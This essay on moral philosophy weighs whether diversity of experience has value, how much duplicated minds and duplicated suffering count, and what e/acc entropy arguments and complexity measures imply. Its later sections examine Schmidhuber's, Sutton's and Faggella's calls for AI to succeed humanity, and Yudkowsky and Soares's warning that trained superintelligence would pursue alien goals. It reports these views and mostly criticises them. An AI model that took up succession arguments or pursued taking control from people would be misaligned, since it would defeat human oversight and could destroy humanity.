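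Finally, Baum and Owe imagine a genie who can rearrange all the matter in the universe in whatever way is morally best. If one arrangement of atoms produces the most well-being, the genie might repeat it everywhere. Baum and Owe disagree about whether to allow this. One would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little well-being for it. They are less sure that diversity deserves such a low weight than that it has some intrinsic value. They are also unsure how to define diversity and whether bad things are worse when they are varied.

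### Diversity of experience

Livermore thinks the only diversity that matters is diversity of experience. He sees no moral difference between Moore's two unseen worlds, so he would have no reason to save the cave or to care what a blargh is. On his view, which he calls heteric welfarism, a world is better if it contains more well-being, distributes it more fairly, and has more varied experiences.

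Livermore's main example is a civilization that sends frozen embryos to other stars. Each ship will become a permanent colony of about a million people. The civilization can build many more ships if they all carry genetically identical sets of a million embryos than if each carries a different set. Livermore stipulates that the identical colonies would contain more well-being in total, even allowing for the risk that one problem could ruin them all, and that the colonists wouldn't mind being near-copies. He still thinks the repetition counts against the identical colonies, much as Sandberg thought it did for his trillion Cotswold villages.

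Livermore also thinks this may explain part of the horror of the Repugnant Conclusion. People who picture a vast population of drab lives may be picturing lives that are all much the same. He finds it less obvious that preferring the larger population would be repugnant if its lives were as varied as those of a small, happy one.

Valuing diversity of experience can conflict with treating people equally. Suppose a doctor has enough medicine for a hundred people and can give it either to a small group with a rare culture or to a hundred members of a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity favours the small group, for reasons unrelated to need. Livermore suggests that equal respect may matter more here, but that diversity might decide who receives a scarce fertility treatment. His theory also implies that making one person happier could make the world worse if it made her life much more ordinary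 without changing anyone else's.

### Running the same mind twice

Livermore's colonists would lead similar lives, but two computers could run exactly the same mind. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification), and argued for Duplication.

One of Bostrom's reasons for rejecting Unification is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain creates no further pain, and torturing a person adds no pain if an exact copy of her resulting brain state already exists somewhere else. Bostrom found this far-fetched, especially because the universe may well be infinite. In an infinite universe, random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

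Another reason to reject Unification is that it would undermine scientific evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In a universe large enough to contain every possible observation, some unlucky observers will measure 3.1 instead. Scientists can still trust their instruments because far more observers get the right reading. But under Unification, repeated experiences count only once, so the two readings would be equally common. Bostrom added that, under Unification, someone's brain might stop producing experience merely because it had entered a state that already existed in another galaxy.

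The argument from pain assumes that copying pain is harmful, so it can't persuade someone who already thinks copying pain is harmless. The argument from evidence is more useful here because it doesn't depend on any view about what is good or bad.

Bostrom also tried to find the moment at which one mind becomes two. In his example, a computer made of copper wires runs a conscious program. Someone splits every component lengthwise by sliding in a thin sheet of insulation, then moves the halves apart. Bostrom thought the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond independently to different inputs. He argued that if the parts are unreliable, there can be a fractional number of identical experiences.

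The philosopher Arnold Zuboff took a very different view in *One Self* (1990). He imagined a person and her duplicate exchanging their bodies bit by bit. She doesn't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end she seems to have done so. He concluded that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom answered that this is a puzzle about how many people there are, and that there could still be two experiences.

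Even if there are two experiences, they might not be worth twice as much as one. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagined that a hundred identical simulations contain everyone alive, and that the organization running them is almost out of money. It can keep one and shut down the other 99, or gamble on a 1 per cent chance of saving all hundred, otherwise losing them all. Both options save one simulation on average, so someone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Wei Dai preferred to keep one for certain, and he took this as a sign that extra copies add little. He didn't know how to reconcile that with his other views, and in November 2025 he still linked to the post in a list of problems he had tried to make clear to others.

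One commenter suggested testing the preference by supposing that somebody else is certain to keep fifty more copies running. The gamble then looks much less frightening, although the same hundred copies are at stake. This suggests that people who choose the safe option mainly want to avoid losing every copy, and they could still think that each copy's happiness counts in full.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter approached the question through economics. He predicted that copying a virtual life would be as cheap as copying software, and that this would come with an explosion of diverse minds. He expected each life to become less valuable, since people value life partly because it is expensive to replace. A government would stop paying his salary if a digital Hutter did the same research for free. People with backups might take up dangerous hobbies,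 since at worst they would lose a day. If AIs were abundant or had backups, he wrote, it might be acceptable to freeze them, experiment on them or even kill them.

Hutter may be right about what people would do, but a low price doesn't show that a life has little intrinsic value. A whipping didn't hurt slaves any less when they were cheap. Backups make some kinds of killing less serious, because the victim can resume most of her life. They don't make torture less serious, because restoring yesterday's backup produces someone who doesn't remember the pain, but the pain still happened.

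### Torturing the copy

Suppose that a second identical experience adds nothing, good or bad. Let $h$ be the harm of torturing one simulated mind. If $n$ exact copies undergo the same torture, the total harm is $h$ whether $n$ is one or a million, and starting a second copy adds

$$h - h = 0.$$

If a second identical copy adds no harm, then stopping one copy does no good while another is still running. Suppose two jailers in different cities run the same program. Each can correctly say that switching off his machine would prevent no harm as long as the other machine keeps running. Yet if both switched off their machines, all the harm would stop.

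The view that identical copies add nothing has stranger results when the copies differ slightly. Suppose two simulated prisoners are identical except that one has grey wallpaper in his cell and the other has blue. If only exact copies add nothing, changing the wallpaper doubles the harm. If near-copies count in proportion to how much they differ, a million prisoners who differ only in their wallpaper together suffer little more harm than one.

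Duplicate suffering is a serious problem for any theory on which the value of experience comes from its pattern. A copy barely changes Kolmogorov complexity or logical depth. A rule that applies these measures to the world as a whole therefore ranks two different books above two identical ones, but it also gives no reason to object to a second torture identical to the first.

Some people accept that torturing identical copies of a mind is no worse than torturing one. A commenter on Wei Dai's post regarded fifty synchronized copies of a tortured mind as one individual in fifty places, and thought fifty could be worse than one only because the copies might diverge. This view is consistent, but in the infinite universe Bostrom considers, it would imply that ordinary torture adds no harm either, since an exact copy of every victim already exists somewhere.

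Another reply is to discount repeated happiness but not repeated suffering. In the extreme form of this view, copies of happiness add nothing, while copies of pain count in full. Suppose a life contains 100 units of happiness and one unit of pain. Then $n$ copies of that life are worth $100 - n$, so a world with 101 copies is worse than an empty one, even though everybody in it is very glad to be alive.

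Livermore avoids this because he counts everyone's well-being in full and treats variety as an additional good. Leaving fairness aside, one could write his view as

$$V = W + \lambda D,$$

where $W$ is total well-being, $D$ is the diversity of good experiences and $\lambda$ is the weight that diversity gets. A second happy copy raises $W$ as much as the first did, and a second tortured copy lowers it as much. Neither changes $D$ if the measure is Weitzman's. Livermore leaves suffering out of $D$ because otherwise an unusual torment could make the world better. Travis Timmerman and Felipe Pereira had criticized a similar difference in treatment as ad hoc, in a theory on which repeated pleasures add nothing to a life but repeated pains make it worse. Livermore answers that well-being and suffering are very different things, and that treating them alike needs a justification too.

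The value of a second copy may depend on whether it is of a feeling or an achievement. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, but mathematics gained hardly more from the two inventions than it would have from one. This fits Yudkowsky's 1997 remark that two copies of the same information are probably worth no more than one. But if both men had had the same toothache, there would have been two toothaches, and as much reason to relieve the second as the first.

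Duplicate achievements may also have value. If a copy of Newton works out calculus on a distant planet, without help or any knowledge of the original, humanity gains no new theorems. But he has still solved a hard problem after years of work, and it would be odd if his life had gone less well because of someone he will never hear of.

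## Entropy, acceleration and the replacement of humanity, 2022–2026

A universe full of varied and flourishing minds could exist without human beings. Goertzel admitted in 2004 that joy and growth alone might not preserve humanity. Since 2022, others have argued to much larger audiences that machines will or should replace humanity.

Some of them call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a name modelled on effective altruism. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

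### From thermodynamics to a duty

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) started from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studies how life could arise from lifeless matter. On their reading, matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings and turn more of it into entropy. Organisms replicate because more organisms use up energy faster, and intelligence helps them find it. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. They call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it directs resources to whatever maintains civilization and makes it grow.

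Jezos and bayeslord based a case against regulation on a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which states that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population grows by 10 per cent a year and the other half not at all. The average growth rate is 5 per cent, and it rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year as the growing half takes over. If everyone grew at 5 per cent, the average would not change. They concluded that a society should let people experiment and compete. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means only the rate of reproduction. The theorem also applies to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics, so an increase in fitness is not necessarily good.

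*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* concludes that people should speed up the whole process and so follow the "will of the universe". It professes no particular allegiance to biological life, and says that intelligence would have to move to other materials to reach the stars.

England's physics is much narrower than this. It builds on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process in reverse:

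$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})} = e^{Q/k_B T}$$

Here $Q$ is the heat that the process releases into surroundings at temperature $T$, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction may turn about one joule of its energy into heat. At room temperature the exponent is about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$, so nobody will ever see that heat return to the ball and set it rolling again.

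England extended this result to compare two possible outcomes of the same process. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critique posted on LessWrong, accepts his derivation and explains its four terms. An outcome is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if there is a simple route to it and back, if more energy turns into heat on the way there, and if the amount of heat varies little between routes. Jezos and bayeslord relied on the amount of heat, but the other three terms can outweigh it.

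Life often hardly changes the amount of heat produced. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Mercury has no life, but it is smaller than Earth and closer to the Sun, so it absorbs about as much sunlight in total. Plants absorb more light than sand does, but painting the Sahara black would also turn more sunlight into heat. All of humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly a six-thousandth of what Earth absorbs from the Sun. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would make a real difference, but England's equation gives no reason to expect one. The equation applies only to systems that receive useful energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole does not.

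Even if the founders were right about the physics, that would not show that people should help the tendency along. If it were as irresistible as gravity, nobody would need to join a movement to support it. If people can resist it, they need to know whether they should, and Moore had already objected to Spencer that being more evolved is not the same as being better. Tumours, for example, are very good at capturing energy and replicating. A reader of the founders' post imagined a doctor who declines to treat someone's mother for cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients should return to the soil.

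The founders could answer that they value civilization and intelligence, and that entropy is only a byproduct. Much of their text fits this reading, since they also wrote about spreading "the light of consciousness/intelligence". That goal is more attractive, but thermodynamics does not support it, and reaching it depends on whether the winners of the competition will be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord told readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would have a thermodynamic advantage. Their only support for this was the idea that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Bostrom had described in 2004 how competition might lead to a society without any conscious beings. If he was right, anyone who follows the "will of the universe" may have to give up on consciousness, and the founders did not say which they would choose.

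The Foundation for American Innovation sums up their position as "expand or die", a choice between building a successor species and freezing technology. This leaves out developing technology at any pace in between.

### Torturing children to blow up a star

People on LessWrong had argued about the same idea years earlier, in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about boredom. One commenter said that human civilization maximizes entropy, which he found hardly more interesting than paperclips. He argued that pleasure exists because it helps animals reproduce, and that they reproduce because that is the best way to turn energy into entropy.

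A critic asked whether Earth really produces much more entropy than Venus. Almost anything anyone does increases entropy, so calling this a goal is like saying that falling objects value being near large masses. The critic added that the principle can't predict whether a civilization would use up the solar system as fast as possible, or slowly to get more computation out of it. The entropy theorist replied that he meant something stronger than the second law of thermodynamics, namely that living systems produce entropy as fast as they can. Another reader thought this idea had worked well for certain physical systems but was hugely speculative as a general law.

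Someone else then asked the entropy theorist about the ethics. Suppose aliens offered to blow up a distant star, which would produce far more entropy than a person could in a lifetime, if he tortured some children to death for the aliens' amusement. Would he do it? He objected that blowing up the star was inefficient, because it might kill living things that would have gone on to produce more entropy. The questioner had meant to exclude that possibility, and asked again. The theorist eventually said that he had only been describing how ecosystems behave. His point was that a simple target can lead to results as complicated as space travel.

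Describing ecosystems does not commit anyone to torture. But he had also warned that people would build a "rather screwed-up civilisation" if they departed too far from what nature selects for, which is a judgement about what is good.

Like Yudkowsky's encryption device, the example with the children shows only that the goal it criticizes would be terrible as a sole aim. A better test of whether entropy is good in itself is a star exploding in an empty galaxy, where it harms nobody and nobody sees it. If the explosion does not make the universe even slightly better, entropy has no intrinsic value in any amount.

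### Cream and coffee

Entropy and complexity are also different goals, and sometimes opposite ones. As cream mixes into coffee, entropy rises the whole time, but complexity rises and then falls. The cup is easy to describe at first, when a white layer sits on top of a black one, and again an hour later, when it is brown all through. In between, tendrils of cream curl through the coffee, and describing them would take much longer.

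Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure this. Their "coffee automaton" is a square grid of cells, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step the computer swaps a particle of cream with an adjacent particle of coffee. To estimate the entropy, they compressed the grid with gzip, an ordinary compression program, and noted the size of the file. To estimate what they call apparent complexity, they blurred the grid by averaging each cell with those around it, sorted the averages into mostly cream, mostly coffee and mixed, and then compressed the result. Blurring removes random detail, so a well-mixed cup counts as simple even though recording the exact position of every particle would take a great many bits.

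Entropy kept rising, while complexity rose to a peak and then fell. On a grid twice as wide, the peak was about twice as high and took about four times as long to reach.

They also ran a version in which the cream particles wander independently and can share a cell. It seemed to show the same peak, but that peak was an illusion. Aaronson and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the blurred picture in this version needs at most about

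$$\log_2 n + \log_2 t$$

bits plus a constant, after allowing small corrections, where $n$ is the width of the grid and $t$ the number of steps. For a grid 100 cells wide after a million steps, this is about 27 bits plus the constant. The false peak came from cells near the border between two categories, which flickered from one to the other. When the three used seven categories and smoothed out the flicker, the false peak flattened, while the peak in the swapping version survived. They could not prove that the surviving peak is real, because a compression program can show only that a short description exists, never that a shorter one doesn't.

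The universe seems to be on a similar course. It began as a smooth, hot plasma, now contains galaxies and planets, and will probably end as a thin scatter of particles in about $10^{100}$ years. So someone who values complexity should stop stirring the coffee while the tendrils are still there, even though more stirring would increase its entropy.

It is less clear whether someone who values complexity should also want civilization to slow down. Erasing a bit of memory takes less energy at lower temperatures, so Sandberg and two colleagues suggested in 2017 that advanced civilizations might be saving their resources until the universe gets colder. Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel answered in 2019 that a civilization can already compute just as efficiently by transferring its waste entropy to the many systems that are still far from equilibrium. If they are right, a civilization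 gains nothing by waiting. Wasting resources would still be a loss for someone who values complexity, though an entropy maximizer would not object to it.

The result also depends on the measure of complexity. Aaronson and colleagues decided against logical depth, partly because a computer can quickly produce intricate patterns such as tendrils. Vidal and Delahaye value logical depth, so by their standard the half-mixed cup may be worth hardly more than the fully mixed one.

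### What a successor would have to be like

Schmidhuber, who thought machines should seek compression progress, has said for years that people should be glad to give way to them. In *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One*, Romero (2023) quotes a 2012 talk in which Schmidhuber called humanity a small stepping stone towards "more and more unfathomable complexity" and advised his audience to be content with that. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he predicts that an AI civilization will cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and that humans cannot follow it, but he finds beauty in being part of the process. He does not require the machines to be conscious or happy in either statement.

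He also doesn't say what he means by complexity, which is a problem given his own view of physics. Schmidhuber has long suggested that a very short program may compute the entire universe. If so, the program and the time would be enough to specify the state of the universe at any moment. Even in the smallest units that physicists use, the age of the universe takes only about 200 bits to write down. The Kolmogorov complexity of the universe would therefore always be tiny, and machines could do almost nothing to raise it. Logical depth could still grow. Apparent complexity could also grow for a while, but it would eventually fall, as it does in the coffee.

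In 2025, Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable.

1. No government or organization can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

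Patel accepted all four steps. But the argument gives no reason to think that people will disappear, because Sutton counts "augmented humans" as successors. If parents everywhere chose to enhance their children and nobody was harmed, that would be a succession too.

In the abstract of his lecture *The future of AI*, Sutton also describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", which people should embrace with courage and pride. But old age is inevitable too, and that is no reason to hasten it. His better reason is that machines would open a fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. Animals and plants replicate without understanding how they work, but he argues that people will understand the minds they design, and that those minds will design others. That would be admirable if it happened. So far, though, engineers don't understand very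 well how the large neural networks they train work, so training them is closer to replication than to design in Sutton's sense.

He asked Patel to set human concerns aside and "take the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick had used almost the same phrase in *The Methods of Ethics*, but he used it to argue that one individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. In Sidgwick's view, the value of a stage of the universe would depend on how well things go for those who live in it.

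Patel replied that kinship is not enough. Nazis were human, and people would still worry if they knew the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, that most people have never had much control over the world, and that it would be wrong to feel entitled to the future because "we are here first". He said it was very important that change be voluntary. But his fourth step predicts that power will go to the most intelligent whether or not anyone agrees to it. He also has a moral reason for sharing control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This suggests he thinks they could have interests, though in the interview he didn't make having interests a condition for succeeding humanity.

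Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about life after humanity, does set conditions for the AI that would succeed us. He coined the phrase "worthy successor", which Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* uses for an AI so advanced that people would willingly hand over control. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that he wants successors to be conscious, to keep creating and renewing themselves ("autopoiesis", a term from biology), and to discover new kinds of value. He thinks the companies racing to build AI give these conditions far too little thought. The astronomer Martin Rees appeared on the podcast in *Martin Rees*, an episode that Faggella subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

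| | What they value in a successor | Must it be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Jezos and bayeslord | More intelligence, a larger civilization, more use of energy | They expect it to be, but don't require it |
| Schmidhuber | Higher complexity | He doesn't say so |
| Sutton | Designed minds that can design others | He doesn't say so |
| Rees | Intelligence beyond the human | Yes |
| Faggella | Consciousness, self-creation, new kinds of value | Yes |

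Requiring consciousness excludes Bostrom's empty society, but not a conscious machine that rebuilds itself every day, discovers things no human could imagine, and hates every moment of it. Faggella would presumably not call such a machine worthy, but to exclude it he needs a condition about welfare, as Solis did.

It is also hard to know whether the condition holds. Another speaker at Faggella's symposium warned against building AI without understanding consciousness. If people handed the world to machines that turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. So anyone who hopes for a worthy successor has a strong reason not to rush. In a future that lasts a billion years, a century's delay takes up one ten-millionth of the time, so it would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of getting the right successor by only one in a million.

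The successor's value also doesn't mean that humanity has to be replaced. Schmidhuber himself points out that most resources are in space, so his machines, like Goertzel's, could spare the Earth and give up very little.

### Whether replacement would be extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, sorts the possible views about human extinction in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), and distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether the state itself would be bad.

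On *equivalence views*, the only bad thing about human extinction is the harm done in the process of going extinct. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity is also bad, because there would be no more happiness, art or science. Sidgwick held such a view and thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better if there were no people, although most people who hold these views oppose killing anyone. Torres mostly favours an equivalence view, which still implies that a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible.

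Believers in worthy successors are hard to classify because the answer depends on who counts as human. Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. If machines with that status killed every human being, humanity in this broad sense would survive, and Torres says the event would be more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not die out even if one of them is working to replace biological humans.

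People who value complexity would regret an extinction that left only bacteria, but they can disagree about replacement. Those who value growth might accept the same deaths if something more complex took people's place, while those who value what already exists can object to both outcomes. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Someone who loves her language, for example, does not feel compensated when a richer one replaces it. Scheffler's point explains why people would mourn what they love and may reasonably protect it, but it doesn't establish that a universe with their successors in it would be worse.

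Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more practical objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that even people who would accept a wonderful successor should not expect to get one. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour improves, rather than writing its goals into it, and the resulting goals may have only a loose connection to what the developers wanted. Natural selection shaped human taste to find energy-rich food, but people ended up making sucralose, which is sweet and supplies almost no energy. They think a superintelligence would likewise pursue whatever odd things its training had led it to want, and that hardly any of the possibilities include happy people or anything else humans would find worthwhile.

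A defender of complexity may not be worried by a machine with a pointless goal, because it might still build telescopes, factories and starships and prove many theorems along the way. The entropy theorist on LessWrong had made a similar observation about simple targets. If complexity is good in itself, such a civilization has some value even if it feels nothing and its goal is to fill a galaxy with paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares would see no value in it, so they and the defender could agree about everything the machine will do and still disagree about whether to build it.

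Their prediction is also open to dispute. Natural selection had no foresight, while developers can test a system and correct it. Today's AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and may pick up human values along with human knowledge. Sutton can't easily use the second reply, because in the same lecture abstract he predicts that future AI will learn from its own experience instead of from human data.
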